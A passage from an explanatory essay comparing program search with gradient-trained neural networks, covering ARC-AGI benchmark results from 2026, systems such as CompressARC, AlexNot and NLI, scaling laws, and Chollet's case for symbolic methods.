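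The numbers that go into the network also take bits to describe. CompressARC adds random noise to them and counts more bits the more precise the network needs them to be. Under the usual formula for this kind of network, a variational autoencoder, a number that can be pure noise takes no bits. A number near 1 that has to be accurate to about 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, the same as one unpredictable cell, so it is worth including only if it makes more than one such cell predictable.

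The penalty on the parameters is only a rough substitute for their description length, the number of bits needed to send them. Writing down 76,000 parameters at 16 bits each would take 1.2 million bits, while six full-size grids take at most 18,000 without any compression. If the parameters were counted this way, sending the grids themselves would always take fewer bits.

Gradient descent lowers the sum of the three loss terms. The test output is unknown, so the network's prediction for it adds nothing to the sum. After training, the network's most probable colours for that grid are the answer. The answer is not guaranteed to be right, but a network trained to describe the examples briefly is more likely to have learned a rule that also applies to the test input.

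This took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. Liao and Gu supplied no grid operations, but they built some knowledge into the network by designing it so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours changes the answer in the corresponding way. The network scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the score of Wind's 142 functions, although the two were tested on different sets of puzzles.

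### The results of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Foundation published the results of that year's contest. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. The previous winning score was 24.03%, and chance differences between sets of 120 puzzles cannot account for a rise of 67 points. Three other teams also passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize, which nobody had won before. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also names Chen as the prize's first winner.

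The teams could not reach this result by renting a larger model, because their systems had to run offline on four mid-range graphics processors. They had 12 hours to finish 240 puzzles, semi-private and private together, which allows 12 minutes of one processor's time per puzzle. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but that explanation is too general to show how much of Chen's score came from written programs.

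*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes in more detail a highly placed system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open LLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, work on each puzzle as coding agents. In its own workspace, each agent writes and tests a program that transforms grids. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and can revise the proposed outputs.

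On the invented puzzle above, such an agent might first write a program that cuts out the larger shape and rotates it by 90 degrees. This program would pass the first example but fail the second, where its output would have the wrong dimensions. Given that mismatch, the agent would try mirroring the shape instead. Wind's program could not use the details of a failure, so it would have had to find the same solution by trying combinations of functions.

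Much of the work went into fitting the LLM into memory. It has well over 100 billion parameters, which take more than 200 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but the four processors have 96 gigabytes in total. The model consists largely of sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them at a time. Frieder's system drops some experts, stores the rest at three bits per parameter, and then trains the reduced model to imitate the original. One submission also used parameters from further training on records of agents at work. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

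Nguyen and Trinh's experiments support this. They used the same open LLM as Frieder under the same limits, with a tool for checking programs, and their best score on the semi-private set was 56.67%. The 30-point difference between their result and Frieder's must therefore come from how the agents work and how the model was prepared.

A second model, with 27 billion parameters, answered each puzzle directly and then wrote a Python program, which the system checked on the examples. When a program passed, its output served as a second answer, which was usually right. Adding these programs, using the available time better and doing some extra training raised the model's score from 26.81% to 44.03%, with little of the gain coming from the training.

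Nguyen and Trinh also tried to train NVARC's network using a large program space. They designed a language for grid rules, selected 12,000 rules that behaved differently from one another, and generated 95,993 puzzles from them. The 89,600 candidate programs were all written differently, but more than a third behaved the same as another candidate on a set of test grids, either directly or after a rotation or reflection.

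Further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised the network's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and no version that also trained on synthetic ones scored higher. The synthetic puzzles came from a language with millions of possible rules, but they were not much like the puzzles that people invent. In the real public set, 70% of outputs have the same dimensions as their inputs, compared with 10% in the synthetic set.

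A much smaller network, trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026, according to Faisal. That is far above TRM's 8%, though the model has about 11 times as many parameters as TRM, and above NVARC's average on the same set of puzzles. It is far below the scores of systems built on large pretrained models.

### AlexNot: how far search gets without a neural network

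*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot evolves programs and favors those with the shortest description length. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge, such as movement and counting, guide the search. A person can read every step of the result, and the system returns a range of answers, each with an estimated probability.

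AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public set of ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent of 16 puzzles out of 120. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call this "on par" with the top three private scores of 2025 at less than one five-thousandth of the cost. The cost comparison is fair, since NVARC spent $0.20 per puzzle. The score comparison is weaker, because AlexNot's developers could look at the public puzzles while they worked, and nobody could look at the private ones.

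Still, the result is better than one might expect, given that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve.

AlexNot finishes all 240 contest puzzles in under five minutes, which leaves almost all of the 12 hours for another system. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the leaderboard. They take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods do better together. They may be right, but one lucky run could also produce a gain this small. NVARC's released network averages 28.96% by itself, and Nguyen and Trinh found a standard deviation of 1.94 points across repeated runs of the same set-up, so the combined score is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average.

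Like AlexNot, the coding agents search for programs that fit the examples, but they score far higher. The largest difference is that an LLM proposes their programs, while AlexNot relies on random changes and hand-written hints.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small video games. ARC Prize describes them as easy and even fun for people. The player gets no instructions, no stated goal and no ready-made examples. The player has to produce examples by acting and watching what changes, and work out what counts as winning.

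The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

(h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels, which combine the rules of earlier ones, count for more. Trying everything, which could solve an easy grid puzzle, now earns a low score even when it works.

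The set-up around a model greatly affects its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September, at a total cost of $26,000. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the Foundation's standard set-up and 100% with an adapter that carries its reasoning from one move to the next. The best score on the standard set-up is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Tufa Labs won the offline contest, where solvers had a single graphics processor for nine hours, with 72.56%. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, but this doesn't make it better than Tufa Labs' system, for the same reasons as with the puzzles.

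A solution to a grid puzzle is a program that turns an input into an output. In these games, a program can instead model the rules by predicting the next screen from the current screen and an action. Each move provides an example, and the player corrects the program if its prediction is wrong. Once the predictions are reliable, the player can try out plans inside the program, and those trials don't count as actions.

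Suppose a person finishes a level in 20 moves. A system that finishes it by trial and error in 40 moves scores 25%. If the system instead uses 5 moves to learn the rules, plans a solution in its model and then carries it out in 20 moves, it uses 25 moves in total and scores 64%.

Frieder's agents do something similar with less structure. They test ideas about the rules with short series of actions, and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The files remain available when earlier text no longer fits in the LLM's limited context, so an agent does not have to rediscover a rule later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, although one submission switched after six hours to parameters trained earlier by reinforcement learning.

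*Algebraic World Model* (2026) builds more explicit models. For the 25 public games, the system wrote 742 concepts as executable code and withdrew 143 when later moves contradicted or superseded them. It organised the rest into object types and rules, with a median of ten rules per game. These programs are short, like those ILP systems learn, but the system has to collect its own data.

The rules for two games accepted every valid screen change on moves not used in learning, and the rules for a third accepted more than 99.4%. Rules that allowed too much would also pass this check, so the results of play are better evidence. The system scored 100% on 23 of the 25 games and at least 97.6% on the other two. However, all of these games are public, and the system's developers could play them while building it.

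## Why program search has not displaced gradient-trained models

The strongest ARC systems of 2026 use large networks trained by gradient descent to write programs that solve the puzzles. Search without a network is still used to fill spreadsheet columns and find formulas, but networks have overtaken it in image recognition, video games and general programming. Some of the likely reasons lie in the search itself and would apply on any computer, while others involve data, human labour and the available hardware.

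### A direction for every parameter

Suppose a model predicts an output as w₁ × a + w₂ × b, with both weights starting at 1. In the first example a is 1, b is 2 and the right output is 8. The model predicts 3, so its squared error is 25. The slope of this error is 2 × (3 − 8) × 1 = −10 for the first weight and 2 × (3 − 8) × 2 = −20 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so both weights should go up, the second by twice as much. A step of 0.05 times the slope raises them to 1.5 and 2. The prediction becomes 5.5 and the squared error falls to 6.25.

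One wrong answer was enough to improve both weights. The same method works with a billion weights, because calculating all the slopes in a network takes only a few times as much work as making the prediction.

A program that is one step away from correct can have a larger error than programs that are further away. Suppose a program learner has to find the second-largest number in a list, and the example is [3, 1, 7, 5] → 5. The right program sorts the list in ascending order, drops the last element and returns the last of the rest. A candidate that reverses the list instead of sorting it has only one wrong step, but it returns 1, which is off by 4. A program that always returns 4 is off by 1, and one that returns the last element of the original list gets exactly 5 by luck.

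The error in a program's output does not show which step to change. With 20 primitives, there are 57 ways to replace one step of a three-step program. If five steps of a 20-step program are wrong, there are about 38 billion ways to replace five steps. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts 20 numbers in one calculation.

The search for formulas has the same problem. *Symbolic Regression via MDLformer-Guided Search* points out that formulas with similar curves can be written in completely different symbols, so the prediction error does not fall steadily as a search approaches the right one. It proposes guiding the search with a measure based on the minimum description length of the data, which does fall steadily. However, Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues (2026), in *How description length tames bloated symbolic regression*, found that genetic programming settled on a formula too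 early when it used description length as its measure of fitness. It did better when it searched for accurate and compact formulas and used description length only to choose among them at the end.

The best reply is that a failed program can provide more information than an error score. Popper uses one failed program to rule out a whole family of others, and an LLM can compare the wrong output with the right one and guess what went wrong. But ruling out bad programs doesn't guarantee finding a good one. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of methods that combine search with neural networks, notes that logical pruning helps little when the task lacks tight logical requirements. Tasks that involve noisy measurements or photographs rarely have such requirements.

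### Giving programs a slope to follow

One compromise is to search for a program's structure and fit its numbers by gradient descent, as symbolic regression does. Chaudhuri describes a system called NEAR, which learned a program to detect when one laboratory mouse is sniffing another. The program returns yes if the mice are close together or if their accelerations differ little. It was 87% accurate, compared with 89% for a neural network that can't be read in this way. A biologist may accept the lower accuracy in exchange for a readable program, but finding its structure still requires a search.

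In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) apply gradient descent to the program's structure as well. Their system, the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), learns its own instructions instead of starting with hand-written ones. One network generates a candidate sequence of instructions from the examples, and a second network carries them out one at a time.

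During the search, a step in the program can be a blend, such as 70% of one instruction and 30% of another. The output changes smoothly as the shares change, so gradient descent can improve the program. The system gradually adjusts the blends until each step is close to a single instruction. On a new task, the system starts from the program the first network proposes and adjusts it until it fits the examples.

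Macfarlane and colleagues tested this on sequences of 20 symbols, using kinds of task that were not in the training data. The comparison methods included in-context learning and test-time training.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | Best rival | NLI's first proposal | NLI after gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the sequence by 1 to 5 places | Shift it by 6 to 10 | 3% | 0% | 99% |
| Shift it by 7 to 9 places | Shift it by 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
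| Apply one operation | Apply two in a row | 29% | 17% | 91% |

All the methods were nearly perfect on tasks like those in training, so they differed in how they handled new combinations. NLI had learned one instruction that shifts a sequence by one place and another that shifts it by two. For a shift of eight, which was not in its training tasks, it used the first instruction four times and the second twice. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed the separate instructions or the step-by-step execution, accuracy on new kinds of task fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

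This is good evidence that gradients can usefully guide the search for a program. But training took 100,000 batches of 512 tasks, or about 51 million tasks in total, so it is not evidence of learning from little data. The search on each new task also takes a lot of computation. Accuracy in the third test kept rising as Macfarlane and colleagues increased the number of starting points, up to 4,096, and gradient steps, up to 400.

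NLI was also trained on 11.6 million short list-processing tasks from the DeepCoder benchmark. It was competitive with ExeDec, which learns from the correct programs as well as from inputs and outputs. NLI's language is still very limited. Its instructions cannot take parameters, so "add 3" and "add 4" need separate instructions, and its programs cannot branch.

### One network for many tasks

PushGP starts its search from random instructions for every task. Training a network costs far more than one such search, but the trained network can be used for any number of tasks. Suppose training costs $100 million and each task then costs 10 cents, while a separate search costs $1 per task. The network becomes cheaper overall after about 111 million tasks, a number that a popular chatbot reaches but no laboratory does.

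Networks can also learn from data that nobody has labelled. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" provides five examples of predicting the next word from the words before it, and the text contains the right answers. A network that gets better at this learns grammar, facts and programming conventions, which are useful for other tasks. That is how GPT-4o could recognise a familiar exercise from its inputs and outputs, while PushGP, which had no such knowledge, could not.

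Chollet agrees that learners need to build on earlier tasks. In *The future of AI*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that many data sets contain too little information to develop a complex model from scratch. He proposes a shared library of program parts, so that each problem would need to be solved only once. DreamCoder showed that such libraries can work, but it built its library for lists from 109 tasks, all of one kind.

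Program search can also use unlabelled data. Yang and Piantadosi's learner found grammars from strings alone, although it took seven days on a small fragment of English. The obstacle is that a program that predicts a large amount of unlabelled text is hard to find.

One advantage of a library is that adding a routine leaves the old ones intact, whereas training a network on something new can damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually avoid this by freezing the network's parameters after training. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed consider freezing a serious limitation. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company, Oak Lab, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any learner that its approximations need constant updating. But Sutton calls catastrophic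 forgetting "totally curable", and they propose to solve it with a network that keeps learning rather than a library of programs.

### The work that goes into primitives

The number of examples a user provides understates the work that program search requires. FlashFill needs only one or two examples, but it took a year and a half to build. Microsoft Research describes designing the rules for such systems as "significant engineering effort".

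Designing a language saves labor only if people use it enough. A designer who works 2,000 hours a year could instead label 720,000 examples at ten seconds each. If the language saves 20 examples per use, it takes roughly 36,000 uses to make up for a year of design. Excel has so many users that FlashFill must have passed this point long ago. A biologist who wants to outline one unusual type of cell would never reach it unless somebody else had already written the operations.

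The work also has to start again in each new domain. FlashFill's operations for finding substrings, for example, are useless for molecules. Even within one domain, the language may lack knowledge that users take for granted. Gust Verbruggen of Microsoft combined FlashFill's method with GPT-3 to address this gap, according to an episode of Ndea's *Abstract Synthesis*, a podcast about program synthesis.

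Networks also involve hidden labour. Chollet writes that more than 25,000 people work full-time on training data for LLMs, reviewing failures and suggesting better answers. Researchers also spent years developing network designs, and other people wrote the training text. But while a primitive for cropping grids helps only with grids, a correction or a new design can improve a single model that many people use for many purposes.

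Hand-written knowledge is still worth the effort when experts know a lot and data are scarce. One example is the textbook chemistry that Progol used for the mutagenicity data. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that neural networks are poorly suited to such cases because they need large data sets and do not easily incorporate expert knowledge.

### Tasks that may have no short program

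Program search can learn from less data only when the right program is short. Everyday language is full of arbitrary facts, such as which sounds mean "dog". Suppose a speaker knows 50,000 words and each involves 20 bits of information that no rule can predict, for a total of a million bits. In a programming language with 20 primitives, a program containing all this information would be about 230,000 primitives long. Even clever search methods usually find programs of a few dozen primitives at most.

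No method could learn such a program from a few examples either. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so a learner that started without these facts would need at least a million labels. Sentences carry more information than labels, but the learner would still need a great many of them.

Photographs are probably also hard to recognise with an explicit program. Chollet considers recognising handwritten digits in ordinary Python, without machine learning. The programmer would have to write functions for tasks such as counting closed loops and finding the centre of mass, and might reach 90% accuracy after thousands of lines. He concedes that training a network is simpler and gives better results, which carries some weight because he is a leading advocate of program synthesis.

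Belle and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, think that a system built on expert knowledge is unlikely to succeed with images or sound unless it leaves the data-heavy part to neural networks. They say that a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels would need 2²⁵⁶ logical statements, but 256 yes-or-no statements are enough to describe any such image, and 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) is the number of possible images. The larger number is still relevant because a rule for classifying images has to work on any of them.

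A short program for recognising photographs may exist, since nobody has proved otherwise, but no algorithm can find the shortest program for every data set. There may also be a short program that learns to recognise them. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that deep networks compress their training data even when the compressed size includes the description of the parameters.

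This is possible even for a network with millions of parameters, because the sender of a message does not have to transmit them. Suppose the sender and receiver both have the pictures, but only the sender has the labels. Both train identical copies of a network on the labels sent so far. For the next label, the sender transmits only the correction to the network's prediction. As with CompressARC's grids, the corrections get shorter as the predictions improve. The receiver can reproduce every parameter by repeating the training, so the message consists of only a short training program and the corrections.

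### Whether networks already prefer simple rules

If neural networks compress data, a preference for simplicity may not be unique to program search. Web Directions' *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, a summary of an interview with Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, says that trained models are biased toward solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them.

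This view helps explain double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as one would expect if it were starting to memorise. With still more parameters, the error falls again. A very large network can fit the training data in many ways, and on this account training tends to find one of the simpler ones. If so, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how complex the learned rule is.

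However, a rule that is simple to write as a program can be hard for a network to learn. Parity has a very short program, but the network that Singhal and colleagues trained on it failed to learn the rule. Chollet gives addition and sorting as examples. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums gets most new ones right but still makes occasional mistakes, because it has only approximated the method. A network trained to sort lists of five numbers usually needs retraining for lists of ten, while a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

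A network's design affects which rules are simple for it. Mohsenvand's network, built around exact comparisons, handled sets a thousand times larger than those it had trained on. NLI handled longer shifts because its design favours repeating an instruction. Ordinary training therefore seems to favour functions that are simple for the particular network. These functions match short programs on only some tasks, and on those tasks program search loses much of its advantage.

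### Scaling laws

Networks also improve in a way that developers can predict. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of several hundred language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the data became. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so using ten times as many parameters divides the second term by about 2.2, and using ten times as much text divides the third by about 1.9. A developer can therefore train small models, fit the curve, and estimate how good a much more expensive model will be before paying to train it.

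Nobody has found a comparable curve for program search. The computation needed for exhaustive search is easy to calculate, but it grows exponentially with the length of the program. Evolutionary search can gain more from extra computation. Langdon's success rate on the Fibonacci problem rose from 1.3% to 47% with a population 25 times as large. But that is one problem, and an investor can't use it to estimate how many new tasks a search a thousand times larger would solve.

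Chollet disputes what the scaling laws show. He argues that the usual tests of LLMs reward memorization, so a larger model will inevitably do better because it stores more answers. His counterexample is the original ARC, on which LLM scores rose only from 0% to around 10% between 2019 and 2025, while the models grew by a factor of about 50,000.

A second kind of scaling, using more computation on each puzzle, then raised the scores much further. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000, so a hundredfold increase in spending added 12 points. Chollet attributes this breakthrough to adaptation at test time rather than the size of the model. That is fair, but the adaptation also consisted of applying more computation to a pretrained network.

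He also predicts in his chapter that ARC-AGI-2 would need more than the test-time methods of 2025. But in 2026 Frieder's coding agents solved most of its puzzles with a newer version of such methods, built on a large pretrained LLM. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula could not have predicted that result, because it predicts average error on text rather than success at a particular task.

### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

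Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues, from seventy years of AI research, that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power overtake those systems in the long run. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

The history of ARC fits this pattern, since hand-written search led for about four years before neural networks passed it. But Sutton names learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computing, so his argument is more against hand-written primitives than against searching for programs. AutoML-Zero, closely in line with his essay, used almost no built-in knowledge, and it needed an enormous search for a modest result.

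LLMs are not a pure case of the bitter lesson either, since they learn from text that people wrote. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton estimates that they amount to only roughly a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab wants its agents to learn from their own experience rather than from human writing.

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, for example, were decades old when graphics processors, designed for video games, made them practical. Belle and Marcus also list these processors among the causes of deep learning's rise, along with better network designs and training methods, and more data.

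Graphics processors are fast when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once. A network layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, nearly all of which can run in parallel. A thousand candidate programs have different instructions and take different branches, so processing units that have to work in step would spend much of their time waiting for one another.

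Hardware is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Program search divides easily among ordinary processors, because each can test its own candidates, and AutoML-Zero had thousands of processors. Faster hardware would also do little to offset the exponential growth in the number of possible programs as their length increases. Hooker's argument better explains where researchers put their effort. They prefer ideas they can test quickly, so for more than a decade far more people worked on improving networks than on finding better ways to search for programs. Nobody knows what the same effort would have achieved in program search.

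### Chollet's case and the search for "symbolic descent"

Chollet's positive argument starts by defining intelligence as the ratio of the range of new situations a system can handle to the information it started with, including both past experience and built-in knowledge. A library of hand-written grid operations counts as built-in knowledge, so it lowers the ratio for program search, as heavy training does for neural networks.

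Chollet distinguishes two ways of forming an abstraction. One is to compare things by similarity, as when somebody sorts beetles into types after seeing many of them. Gradient-trained networks are good at this. The other is to look for exactly the same structure in different things, as when a programmer notices that two functions share a routine. Two instances can be enough for that, but Chollet thinks networks are very bad at it. He wants systems that use both, with a network guiding the program search by suggesting a few approaches to try, much as a programmer's intuition does.

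Some of his claims about LLMs are out of date. The chapter describes them as unable to combine what they know into new programs, but the coding agents of 2026 do this on previously unpublished puzzles. Their results still support another part of his argument, because much of their success comes from writing, testing and revising programs for each puzzle.

In January 2025, Chollet and Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop started a laboratory called Ndea to pursue this approach. Chollet saw "a small but real chance" of building AI that learns at least as efficiently as people, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans*. Ndea's home page compared program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012 and called the two equally important. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to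 AGI*, the plan was for a network to extract reusable parts from large data sets and suggest promising candidates. A symbolic search would then assemble the parts into a program, and new parts would go into a library.

By April 2026, Ndea's stated aim was more radical. That month it quoted Chollet as saying that the laboratory was trying to build "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", using a method called symbolic descent. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of the podcast in which he said this, the goal is to find the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, with symbolic descent playing the role that gradient descent plays for networks. The summary puts his estimate of the chance of success at around 10% to 15%.

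If symbolic descent worked, it would answer the first objection to program search, that a failed program gives no direction for improvement. But in its posts from January to June 2026, Ndea announced no result and did not explain how symbolic descent chooses its next step. The posts are mainly podcast episodes and include a job advertisement for an expert in guiding search with deep learning.

Ndea's staff have published work on both gradient-based and symbolic methods. Clément Bonnet helped develop NLI, which relies on gradient descent. Céline Hocquette, whose rules about single positions made Popper much more accurate on list tasks, works on symbolic learning at Ndea.

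Other researchers who favour symbolic methods are more cautious about replacing neural networks. Case and Danger extended AlexNot to recover differential equations from short, noisy series of measurements, again without a neural network. But they write that the field should not return to purely symbolic AI, and they present their system as a proof of concept for combining symbolic methods with neural networks.
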